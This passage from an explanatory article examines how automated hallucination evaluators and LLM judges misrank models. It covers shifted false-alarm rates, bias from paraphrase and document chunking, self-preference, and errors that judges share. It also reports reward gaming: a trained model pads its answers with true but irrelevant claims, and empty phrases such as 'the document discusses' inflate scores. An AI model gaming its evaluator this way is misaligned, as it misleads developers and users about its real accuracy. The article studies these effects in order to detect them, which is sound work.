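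The direction of the error varies between datasets. gpt-4-turbo's flagged rates were much too low on these summaries and much too high on ExpertQA, where it flagged 62% of the claims in plain GPT-4's answers, while the human labels marked only 27% as unsupported. On RAGTruth, nearly every evaluator's rate was too high for nearly every system. Errors are also larger when whole responses are judged instead of single claims. On MediaSum, gpt-4-turbo's largest underestimate was 12.9 points for claims and 29.8 points for summaries. Such errors can also mislead people about how much room for improvement remains on a task.

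### How often the evaluators got a comparison wrong

A wrong hallucination rate would matter less if the evaluators still ranked the systems correctly. To test this, Godbole and Jia took the eight sets with six systems each and compared the systems in pairs. For each pair, they ran one significance test (a two-proportion z-test at the 5% level) on the human labels and another on the evaluator's flags. Each test could find that the first system was better, that the second was better, or that the difference was too small to tell from chance. They counted an error whenever the two tests gave different results.

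By this measure gpt-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of pairs and Bespoke-7B on 20%, averaged over the eight sets. (The paper's detailed tables give nearly 23% for Bespoke-7B.) It is easy to misread these figures as the share of pairs in which the evaluator picked the worse system. Most of the errors are disagreements about whether a difference is significant, and adding up the counts in the detailed tables makes this clear:

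| | gpt-4-turbo | Bespoke-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Significant difference by human labels (47 pairs)** | | | |
| Evaluator finds the same winner | 37 | 35 | 36 |
| Evaluator finds no significant difference | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Evaluator finds the opposite winner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **No significant difference by human labels (46 pairs)** | | | |
| Evaluator agrees | 32 | 38 | 33 |
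| Evaluator finds a winner | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The human labels show 47 significant differences. Across the five evaluators, that gave 235 chances for an outright reversal, and only one occurred. This is good evidence for the evaluators, at least where the difference in the human labels is large enough to detect in samples of this size.

The results in the bottom row are less reassuring. Developers publish a comparison when the evaluator finds a winner, so readers need to know how often such findings are right. Of the 51 significant differences that gpt-4-turbo found, 14 (27%) had no support in the human labels. For Bespoke-7B, 8 of 43 (19%) had none. These shares probably somewhat overstate how often the announced winner is no better at all. Some of the differences may be real but too small for the human labels to establish, and a pair also counts as an error if one test just reaches the 5%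 level and the other just misses it.

Godbole and Jia state in a footnote that no evaluator reversed a significant difference, but their table for RAGTruth lists one reversal, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on the question-answering part, RAGTruth-MARCO. The published rates suggest that the pair was Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. Human annotators labeled 3.6% of Llama's claims and 8.4% of Mistral's as hallucinated, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 32.3% and 26.2%. The footnote and table are the same in the preprint and the final ACL version, but the introduction changed. Godbole and Jia first warned that evaluators' errors can lead to a poor ranking of systems, then wrote in the final version that current benchmarks may be insufficient to test whether evaluators rank systems correctly. The later statement fits the evidence better, because with six similar systems and few claims from each, about half of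 the pairs have no clear winner.

### Differences that shrink

The counts don't show why an evaluator went wrong, and the fix depends on the cause. In the simplest case, the evaluator treats all systems alike but makes the differences between them look smaller than they are.

This is roughly what happened with Bespoke-7B on TofuEval-MeetingBank, a set of meeting summaries. The human-labeled hallucination rates ran from 11.8% to 22.4%, and five pairs of systems differed significantly. Bespoke-7B detected none of these five differences. Its estimates were otherwise good, with every system's flagged rate within 4.3 points of the human rate. On this dataset it caught 64% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 9% of sound claims, so *J* was 0.54. From these two rates, the formula predicts every system's flagged rate to within two points. It also predicts that the 10.6-point gap between the best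 and worst systems would shrink to 5.8 points, and the gap in Bespoke-7B's flagged rates was 5.5.

The evaluator ranked the best two systems first and gave the other four similar, higher hallucination rates, but the test had too few claims to establish a gap half that size. A larger test would probably have fixed this.

### A winner that the human labels do not support

Model-Extra, the MediaSum system with the unusually low flagged rate, is a more serious case. According to the human labels, 49.0% of its summaries contained a hallucination, the highest rate of the six systems. The other five ranged from 37.5% to 41.9%. But gpt-4-turbo flagged only 19.2% of Model-Extra's summaries, the lowest rate of the six.

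The human labels don't show that Model-Extra, which the evaluator ranked first, was worse than the other systems. It had the most summaries with errors, but the percentages imply only about 104 summaries per system, so 51 of Model-Extra's had an error, compared with 39 of the best system's. A z-test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09. Comparing Model-Extra with the other five systems combined gives about 0.06, which is too low because Model-Extra was singled out after it was seen to come last. Its human-labeled error rate per claim was 19.2%, in the middle of the group.

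The human labels don't support calling Model-Extra better either. At claim level, gpt-4-turbo found five significant differences between systems on this dataset, while the human labels showed none. All five must involve Model-Extra, since the other systems' flagged rates lie within 1.5 points of each other. Someone who relied on gpt-4-turbo alone would have reported that Model-Extra hallucinates significantly less than every competitor, at about half their rate.

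The cause here is missed hallucinations. If 19.2% of the claims were hallucinated and the evaluator flagged only 6.3%, it caught at most a third of the hallucinations, even if every flag was right. If it wrongly flagged 4% of Model-Extra's non-hallucinated claims, as it did across the dataset, it caught only about 17% of the hallucinations. Across all six systems, it caught 41%.

Using a second evaluator would have given reason to doubt this result. All three MiniCheck classifiers flagged a larger share of Model-Extra's summaries than of any other model's, which matches the human ranking.

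### False alarms that depend on the model

On RAGTruth-MARCO, the trouble comes from false alarms. An outsider can estimate a false-alarm rate for each system even without the labels for single claims, because the human rate and the flagged rate together set limits on it. The rate is highest if every flag was a false alarm, which gives *q* / (1 − *h*). It is lowest if the evaluator caught every hallucination, so that only the remaining flags were false alarms, which gives (*q* − *h*) / (1 − *h*). When hallucinations are rare, the two limits lie close together. For Bespoke-7B they are:

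| System | True rate (human labels) | Flagged rate | Lowest possible *f* | Highest possible *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 4.3% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9% | 8.0% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 23% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.0% | 24.5% | 19% | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0% | 27.6% | 22% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.4% | 23.9% | 17% | 26% |

So Bespoke-7B wrongly flagged at most about 4% of GPT-4's sound claims and at least 23% of Llama-2-70B's. Its false-alarm rate differed between the two systems, whatever its sensitivity. This is the unequal treatment analyzed in the previous section, and the gap is far larger than the 6 points in that section's invented example.

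The effect on comparisons varies from pair to pair. Between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, the evaluator ranks the two correctly but inflates a true gap of 3 points to almost 22, though the relative reduction, about 83%, happens to be right. Between Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, it gets the order wrong. Llama's true rate was less than half of Mistral's, but its flagged rate was slightly higher. The table of errors lists this pair as a missed difference, not a reversal, because the gap in flagged rates was too small to be significant, but a larger test would only have made the wrong order more convincing.

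Bespoke-7B also overstated Llama-2-70B's hallucination rate in RAGTruth-Yelp, where systems turn structured data into text. Human labels gave Llama-2-70B the lowest rate of the four open systems (19.5%), but Bespoke-7B flagged it most often (50.8%). Godbole and Jia link evaluators' errors partly to how closely a claim copies the wording of its document and partly to how long documents are split into chunks. Both factors can differ between models.

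Adding evaluators exposed the problem in the Model-Extra case, but it doesn't always. In ExpertQA, human annotators marked 16.7% of Bing Chat's claims as unsupported and 20.3% of those from a GPT-4 system, rr_sphere_gpt4, a difference that was not statistically significant. All five evaluators gave Bing Chat the higher rate, four of them by more than 20 points. One evaluator, gpt-4-turbo, marked 34.1% of Bing Chat's claims as unsupported and 9.8% of the GPT-4 system's, which a developer could have announced as a 71% reduction in hallucinations.

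The evaluators may not be entirely at fault. They all did poorly on ExpertQA, and Godbole and Jia note earlier research which found that people and evaluators often judge attribution using different information. Either way, five evaluators agreed on a winner that the human labels did not support, so their agreement could not replace checking against human labels.

### Where the rankings held up

On LFQA, another set of long answers, the evaluators did very well. By human labels, hallucination rates ran from 7.4% for WebGPT, which answered with the help of web pages, to 78.9% for the worst system. Bespoke-7B agreed with the human labels on all 15 pairs, and gpt-4-turbo on 14. Bespoke-7B's rates were also close to the human ones. For the four best systems, it gave 7%, 17%, 25% and 37%, compared with 7%, 18%, 29% and 42% by human labels. Every evaluator reversed the order of the two worst systems,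 which were less than 3 points apart by human labels.

An evaluator can also rank systems correctly when the differences between them are smaller. On the part of RAGTruth that uses CNN and Daily Mail articles, gpt-4-turbo ordered all six systems correctly, although their human-labeled hallucination rates ranged only from 0.8% to 13.5%. Its false-alarm rate was about 5%, and the share of responses it flagged for each system was within 4 percentage points of the human-labeled rate.

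Godbole and Jia also calculated correlations between human and flagged rates on the six sets where the systems weren't too close together. Each of the five evaluators had an average Pearson correlation, which measures how well the two sets of rates fit a straight line, between 0.84 and 0.93. A few very good or very bad systems can be enough to produce correlations this high. On RAGTruth-MARCO, Bespoke-7B reached 0.83 because both GPT models were far ahead of the open models on both rates, but it still put 4 of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

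Kendall's τ measures only whether pairs of systems are in the right order. It is 1 if all pairs are, and with six systems each wrong pair lowers it by about 0.13. The average τ was 0.84 for gpt-4-turbo, or about one wrong pair per set, and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B, or about two and a half. Unlike the significance tests, τ counts a wrong order between two nearly equal systems as a full error, so it is a harsh measure when the systems in a set are close.

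The evaluators were thus fairly reliable at telling a good system from a bad one, but much less reliable at ranking systems of similar quality. When developers compare a new model with their previous one or with a close competitor, the two models are often similar in quality.

### More models, weaker metrics

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested a wider range of metrics, from word overlap to GPT-4 as a judge. They used four datasets and 37 open models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the metrics with human labels on only two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, which came with labelled responses from earlier systems.

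GPT-4 was the most dependable evaluator. Its weighted F1 score averaged 0.74 and never fell below 0.66, while random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56. Critic, a classifier that its developers had trained on dialogues, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on the dialogues in Begin. On HaluEval it scored only 0.49 and 0.53, no better than guessing, so testing it on Begin alone would have been misleading.

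Agreement between metrics could also be misleading. On two parts of Begin, two of the metrics were both right about more than 80% of responses. But Kulkarni and colleagues found that both were labelling every response as hallucinated. Most responses in those parts were hallucinated, so the two metrics agreed with each other, and with better metrics, without distinguishing hallucinated responses from the rest.

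The 37 models wrote new responses for the other two datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial. By nearly all the metrics, instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, hallucinated less than the base models they come from. Results for model size varied by metric. Critic's scores differed significantly with size on TruthfulQA but not on FaithDial, while scores from K-BertScore, which measures similarity to the source text, differed significantly on FaithDial but not on TruthfulQA.

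Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. K-BertScore gave these responses low scores, while Critic and GPT-4 gave them high ones, so the result of comparing Gemma with another model family could depend entirely on the metric. The study has no human labels for these responses, so it can't show which metrics are right. GPT-4 is also an old judge by now, and most of the other metrics are older.

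### Evaluators from 2026

Better evaluators could have reduced these problems, and there is some evidence of progress on single claims. Among the older general models that *HalluGuard* (2025) lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o have the highest average balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, at 77.2% and 75.9%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.5% for its own system, which combines the answers of three models, and practically the same for the best single model on the leaderboard in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson both work for the company that built GauntletScore, but they froze the system before running the test and released its individual predictions.

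An increase from 77.2% to 79.5% raises *J* from about 0.54 to 0.59, a modest gain for two years. Scores on ExpertQA have not improved and are still around 60%. There may be a problem with the dataset's labels, since so many different evaluators have stopped at the same level.

Equal scores can also still hide different errors. Two of the three models inside GauntletScore, when used alone, caught about 67% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11% of supported ones. Those rates are close to the averages for gpt-4-turbo in Godbole and Jia's data (66% and 12%). The third model was stricter. On a sample of 2,992 claims, its balanced accuracy was within 0.4 points of the full system's, but it wrongly flagged 2.7 points more of the supported claims and caught 2 points more of the unsupported ones. If those differences held for a model with a true hallucination rate of 5%, the stricter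 evaluator would report a rate about 2.7 points higher, even though the two are nearly tied on the leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson break down their results by dataset and not by the system that wrote each claim, so their results don't show whether current evaluators treat systems more equally, but someone could check this with the predictions they released.

Smaller studies have found good agreement between current judges and people. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators, each of whom labelled about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of claims and with the other on 95%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 82% and 94%. In the second annotator's sample, Gemini flagged all 46 unsupported claims, and about one in ten of its flags was wrong. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one annotator labelled 492 sentences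 from summaries. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

The quality of the human labels limits how much such figures can show. For *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled the same 200 claims and agreed on only 73%. The judge, gpt-5-nano, agreed with each student on about 77%, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators re-examined summaries where the original labels conflicted with the models' verdicts. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of conflicts in one dataset and 73% in the other, and the models' measured accuracy rose under the new labels. Some of the errors reported in older studies, including Godbole and Jia's,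 may also be labelling mistakes.

High agreement with human labels on single claims doesn't show that a judge compares models fairly. The 2026 evidence on fair comparison is thinner and less reassuring than the evidence on single claims. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine systems and checked the resulting rankings against human votes on general quality, not hallucination. Two judges each put 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order (a Kendall's τ of 0.889). Two others got 6 pairs wrong, and the fifth got 15 wrong, not much better than a random order. A majority vote of all five got 4 wrong, which was worse than either of the best two judges. With only nine systems, chance could explain much of the spread between judges.

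In a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five current judges each checked 200 responses from each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, for hallucinations. All five flagged the Qwen model more often, but they disagreed on the size of the gap. Four judges found a gap of between 1 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 39% of the Qwen model's responses and 21.5% of the Granite model's, a clearly significant gap of 17.5 points. A developer who used only this judge could have announced that the Granite model hallucinates 45% less, but none of the other judges' results would have supported a claim that it hallucinates less. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol caught real hallucinations that the other judges missed or raised more false alarms on the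 Qwen model.

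## Which features of a model's writing mislead an evaluator?

In Godbole and Jia's data, Bespoke-7B wrongly flagged far more of Llama-2-70B's sound claims than of GPT-4's, and gpt-4-turbo missed most of Model-Extra's hallucinations. Godbole and Jia don't trace either result to a single cause. But several experiments have found writing habits that change how often an evaluator flags a model's claims without changing how much the model hallucinates, and compared models often differ in these habits.

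### Copied text and paraphrase

Godbole and Jia measured how closely a claim copies its document with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of the claim's bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) that also occur in the document. Suppose the whole document is "The council approved the budget on 4 May". The false claim "The council approved the budget on 5 May" has seven bigrams, five of which are in the document, so it scores 71%. The true claim "Councillors passed the spending plan in early May" shares no bigrams with the document, so it scores 0%.

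Within each type of task, the researchers sorted the claims into five groups by how much wording each claim shared with its document. In summaries and long answers, the evaluators caught only about half of the hallucinated claims in the group that copied most heavily. All the evaluators flagged sound claims more often when those claims shared less wording with their documents.

Evaluators therefore favor a model that copies from the document over one that paraphrases. They raise fewer false alarms on copied text and are more likely to miss its errors, such as one wrong date in a copied sentence. The wording itself may not be the cause, since a paraphrased claim more often requires an inference from the document, which is harder to check. This makes little difference to a comparison, because the model that paraphrases still receives more false alarms.

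Anyone with the outputs and the documents can calculate each model's average ROUGE-2 precision. If one model copies much more than the other, the claims to check by hand are the copied ones that the evaluator passed and the paraphrased ones that it flagged. Godbole and Jia don't report ROUGE-2 precision for each system, so their results can't show whether paraphrase explains Llama-2-70B's false alarms.

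### Documents cut into pieces

Evaluators that split long documents into chunks have trouble checking claims that combine information from distant passages. If a report gives one factory's closing year on page 2 and another's on page 30, no single chunk supports the claim that both closed in the same year.

To isolate the effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-7B on whole documents and again on chunks of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Chunking made the largest difference on Wice, a set of human-written Wikipedia sentences. Among Wice claims with long documents, the false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims that the evaluator rejected) rose from 15.6% to 36.7%, while sensitivity rose by only about 4 points. On the other datasets, the false-alarm rate rose by 0.4 to 9.4 points.

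Splitting articles can also change which model appears to hallucinate less. In the RAGTruth summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, human annotators marked 9.6% of Llama-2-13B's claims as hallucinated and 13.5% of Mistral-7B's. With whole articles, Bespoke-7B flagged 15.7% of Llama-2-13B's claims and 16.2% of Mistral-7B's. With split articles, it flagged 25.9% and 21.1%, which wrongly makes Mistral-7B look better by nearly 5 points. This is only one pair of models, but only the splitting differed between the two runs. Splitting can't explain the false alarms on Llama-2-70B's claims in RAGTruth-MARCO, though, because Bespoke-7B flagged about 26% of those claims with or without it.

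Splitting documents into chunks favors models whose sentences each restate a single passage. A reader can first compare the evaluator's input limit with the length of the documents. Godbole and Jia also suggest a test that needs no human labels, R2-diff, which is the claim's ROUGE-2 precision against the whole document minus its precision against the best single chunk. A positive value means that the claim's wording is spread over several chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting changed more than 10% of the verdicts on such claims from supported to unsupported, while the opposite change always stayed below 5%. If one model writes many more of these claims than the other, an evaluator that splits documents will probably score it unfairly low.

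### Phrases that raise a score

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) ran a series of stress tests on six evaluators. Five were specialized programs, including the trained classifiers MiniCheck and AlignScore. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini, prompted to score how consistent a summary is with its source.

They trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if the classifier was confidently wrong. All six evaluators did worse on the hard summaries, so some of their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks probably comes from cases that need little understanding of the text. The drop may be partly due to mistaken human labels, since summaries with such labels would also tend to fall into the hard group.

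The next test used summaries with a known error. Ramprasad and Wallace paired each one with a version that a person had corrected and several that GPT-4 had reworded without changing the meaning. An evaluator should raise its score for the correction and barely change it for the rewording. GPT-4o-mini did this consistently, but some of the specialized programs changed their scores more for harmless edits than for corrections. For most of them, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised the score at least as much as fixing the error. MiniCheck and another program, UniEval, often lowered their scores when a sentence used "not" to express the same meaning.

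Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise scores with text that has no content. They looked for word pairs that were common in the highest-scoring summaries and settled on the phrase "the document discusses". Four of the six evaluators scored this phrase alone more than 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding such phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting a factual error. This gain was often larger than the score difference between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and small ones such as Llama-7B. In one example, chosen because it was striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 threshold that Godbole and Jia used for a supported claim.

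Many models habitually write "The article discusses...", and a model that does so more often than its competitor may score better for that reason alone, even if nobody built it to cheat. To check, a reader can delete such phrases from both models' outputs and run the evaluator again.

The added phrases hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, but it partly relied on facts from its training when judging summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it documents with facts from Wikipedia replaced by false ones. A summary that matches the altered document should score higher than one that is true of the world but contradicts the document. GPT-4o-mini got this order wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. This reliance favors a model that adds true background facts, which is hallucination in the source-based sense. Testing the judge on some documents with deliberately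 altered facts would show how much it relies on outside facts.

### True claims that add nothing

A model's factuality score can also rise without the model making fewer false claims, even if the evaluator labels every claim correctly. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and two are false, so 80% are supported. If the model adds ten obvious truths, 90% are supported and the claim-level hallucination rate has halved, but the answer still contains the same two false claims. Repeating a true claim in other words has the same effect if the evaluator counts each version.

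Correct but irrelevant facts can raise an answer's score. In early experiments for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well for both accuracy and detail, though it said almost nothing about Wildes. Very short answers also have an advantage, because one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty, and both can score 100% for accuracy.

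A response-level rate removes the advantage of padding, since an answer with two false claims still counts as wrong however much padding it contains. But it favours short answers even more, as the first section explained. Readers should therefore look for the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer as well as the percentage, and for some measure of whether the answers address the question.

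When a judge ranks whole answers for quality, longer answers usually rank higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all the answers. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote them.

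### Judges that share a model's style or mistakes

In the same experiment, each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher, on average, than the other seven did, even though the models' names were hidden. The difference averaged 1.22 places and ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 200 questions, showing the names slightly reduced the difference, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding them does little to prevent the effect.

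*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) suggests that a judge may favour its own text because that text is usually easy for it to predict, whether or not it recognizes the text as its own. Judges overrated text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. If this explanation is right, a judge would also favour other models that write in a similar style.

These rankings are only indirect evidence about hallucination, because Ansari and colleagues asked for an overall clinical judgment, with accuracy as one of five criteria. Doctors had also not finished checking the answers. A judge can also rank its own answers higher than other judges do while giving them lower scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale.

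Questions with known answers give a clearer test. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each judge compare its own answer with another model's on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 73% of the time.

A judge that doesn't know the right answer may accept a wrong one from any model, so favouring its own wrong answers doesn't necessarily show self-preference. To separate the two, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. Across reruns of four earlier studies, the judges' general weakness on such questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In their MMLU data, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers with a probability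 of 62%, 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, the remaining gap was between 9 and 12 points for three small models, though the reference labels came from other models rather than people.

Other studies have found little or no self-preference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports at most a small self-preference when judges marked short answers taken from a passage. It looked for wrong answers accepted by the model that wrote them but by no other judge, so it would miss a mistake that several judges share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from the judges' scores and found no significant preference for a judge's own model family. The effect can also vary by judge. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

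For factual labels, shared mistakes are probably a bigger problem than self-preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A judge that relies on its own answers will pass false claims that match its own mistakes. It will also mark down a more accurate model, because it counts correct answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

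The judge's errors favor weaker models from its own family and count against models stronger than the judge. A reader can check who made the judge and whether it had a document, a reference answer or search results to use besides its own beliefs. Repeating the comparison with another company's judge is a good test for self-preference but a weak one for shared mistakes.

### Models trained on the evaluator's verdicts

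Developers also use evaluators to improve their models, which can make the same evaluators useless for measuring the result. In the simplest case, a system checks its own drafts with an evaluator and deletes every claim the evaluator flags. In the first section's invented table, 100 of the 1,000 claims were hallucinated. The evaluator flagged 125 claims, so deleting those leaves 875, including the 20 hallucinations it missed. The true hallucination rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, a large improvement. But if the same evaluator then measures the system and gives the same verdicts, the measured rate will be 0%.

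The evaluator would flag 6.5% of the claims from a model with a true hallucination rate of 2% and no such filter, so this slightly better model would look much worse than the filtered system. The evaluator's sensitivity on the filtered system is zero because the filter has left only hallucinations that the evaluator can't detect.

Training is less tidy than deleting claims, because a model can also learn new ways to please the evaluator. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several different rewards. They scored its answers with VeriScore, which extracts claims and checks them against Google results. GPT-4o then judged whether each trained model's answers were better than the original model's. The figures are averages over six benchmarks:

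| Reward in training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and number supported | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share supported and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

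The model with the best factuality score gave the least useful answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that its answers contained general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The share of unsupported claims fell from 55% in the original model to 25.5% in this one, but GPT-4o preferred the new model only 37% of the time. A developer who published only the share of unsupported claims could announce a 54% reduction in hallucinations.

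Padding can't be the whole explanation, because the number of unsupported claims per answer also fell by about half. It isn't clear how much of that fall reflects greater truthfulness, since nobody checked the answers by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore, which uses different models, and tested with the original. This gives some protection against learning one model's quirks, but both versions extract claims and search for evidence in much the same way. The researchers acknowledge the risk that training fitted the model to the evaluator.

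Adding a reward for relevance made the answers more useful and lowered factuality by only a few points. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reports a similar result for rewards that count how many required points an answer covers: models learned to exploit such a reward, but did so less when each part of the answer also had to be necessary and correct. In both cases, however, another automated evaluator supplied part of the extra reward, and a model can learn to exploit that evaluator too.

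A model gains an advantage if its developer used the evaluator, or a similar one, to train it or filter its answers. Readers can check the developer's technical report for the reward used in training and for any checker that runs before an answer appears. If either resembles the evaluator used in the published comparison, the most useful claims to check by hand are those the evaluator passed, because the remaining errors will be among them.

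### How much stronger judges help

Many of these experiments used small or old evaluators, and better ones remove some of the faults. A judge that reads the whole document avoids the problems caused by splitting it into chunks. GPT-4o-mini, though never among the strongest models, resisted the empty phrases that misled specialized programs. In RAGTruth-Yelp, gpt-4-turbo's flagged rates were off by 4 points on average, compared with about 15 for Bespoke-7B. Chen, Wei and colleagues also found that models that did better on MMLU were generally better at judging other models' MMLU answers, with a correlation of 0.71.

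Godbole and Jia found that gpt-4-turbo was also biased against paraphrase, even though it read whole documents. On RAGTruth-MARCO, its flagged rates were off by almost 13 points on average, only slightly better than Bespoke-7B's 14. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results once they accounted for the judge's general weakness. Padding an answer with true claims lowers its claim-level hallucination rate even when the judge is accurate.

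Shared mistakes may even become a larger part of the problem as judges improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The pairs test general quality, not only factuality. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To express what this costs, Hossain and colleagues calculate the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors:

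n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For these three judges, the result is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that two different kinds of judge tended to make the same errors, even with each vendor's more capable models.

Weaker judges make different mistakes, so adding them to a panel brings in more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the six frontier models (90.0%) but less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 by themselves (93.3%).

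## Can an automated score show that a task is solved?

Some announcements suggest that the best model has almost stopped hallucinating on a task. That claim depends on the model's actual hallucination rate, not just its rank, so evaluator errors that would cancel out in a comparison now matter. On TofuEval-MediaSum, MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated the hallucination rates of all six systems by 11 to 15 percentage points. Such a uniform error does little harm to a ranking, but it badly misleads anyone judging how close a system is to solving the task.

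### Two ways to misjudge the room left

The room left for improvement on a task is called headroom. Godbole and Jia measure it as the hallucination rate of the best system tested. For each dataset they compared the lowest human-labelled rate with the lowest flagged rate that each evaluator gave to any system. The table shows five of the datasets, in percent of claims:

| Dataset | Human labels | gpt-4-turbo | gpt-3.5-turbo | Bespoke-7B | MiniCheck-FT5 | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
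|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 18.6 | 6.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| ExpertQA | 11.7 | 8.7 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| LFQA | 7.4 | 6.5 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| RAGTruth-Yelp | 2.7 | 1.5 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 37.1 | 24.8 |
| RAGTruth-MARCO | 0.6 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |

An evaluator that misses hallucinations makes a task look closer to solved than it is. On TofuEval-MediaSum, the best system hallucinated in 18.6% of its claims, but gpt-4-turbo's estimate was 6.3%. An evaluator that raises many false alarms makes a task look further from solved. MiniCheck-RoBERTa's estimate on the same dataset was 29.7%, and on RAGTruth-Yelp, MiniCheck-FT5's estimate was 37.1%, where people had found 2.7%. The evaluators did best on LFQA, where four of the five came within about two percentage points of the human figure.

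The 6.3% is too low for two reasons. First, gpt-4-turbo missed many hallucinations by the system that was truly best, flagging only 11.2% of its claims. Second, the 6.3% belongs to a different system, Model-Extra, which people put at 19.2%. Taking the lowest score favors systems whose hallucinations the evaluator misses, and here it lowered the estimate by another 4.9 points. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low even if the evaluator is right on average.

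An automated evaluator can also get the headroom figure right by luck. On AggreFact-CNN, a set of older news summaries, human labels and gpt-4-turbo both gave 4.0%, but for different systems. The human figure was for T5, which gpt-4-turbo rated at 8.0%. The gpt-4-turbo figure was for two versions of Pegasus, whose human-labelled rates were 6.0% and 9.6%.

The evaluator's errors were larger for small models. On RAGTruth's recent news articles, the better of the two 7-billion-parameter models hallucinated in 11.1% of its claims, but gpt-4-turbo estimated 18.4% or higher for both. For the two OpenAI models, the corresponding figures were 0.8% and 1.7%. A company that can only run a small model might wrongly conclude from the evaluator's estimate that its model can't do the task.

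### The score of a perfect model

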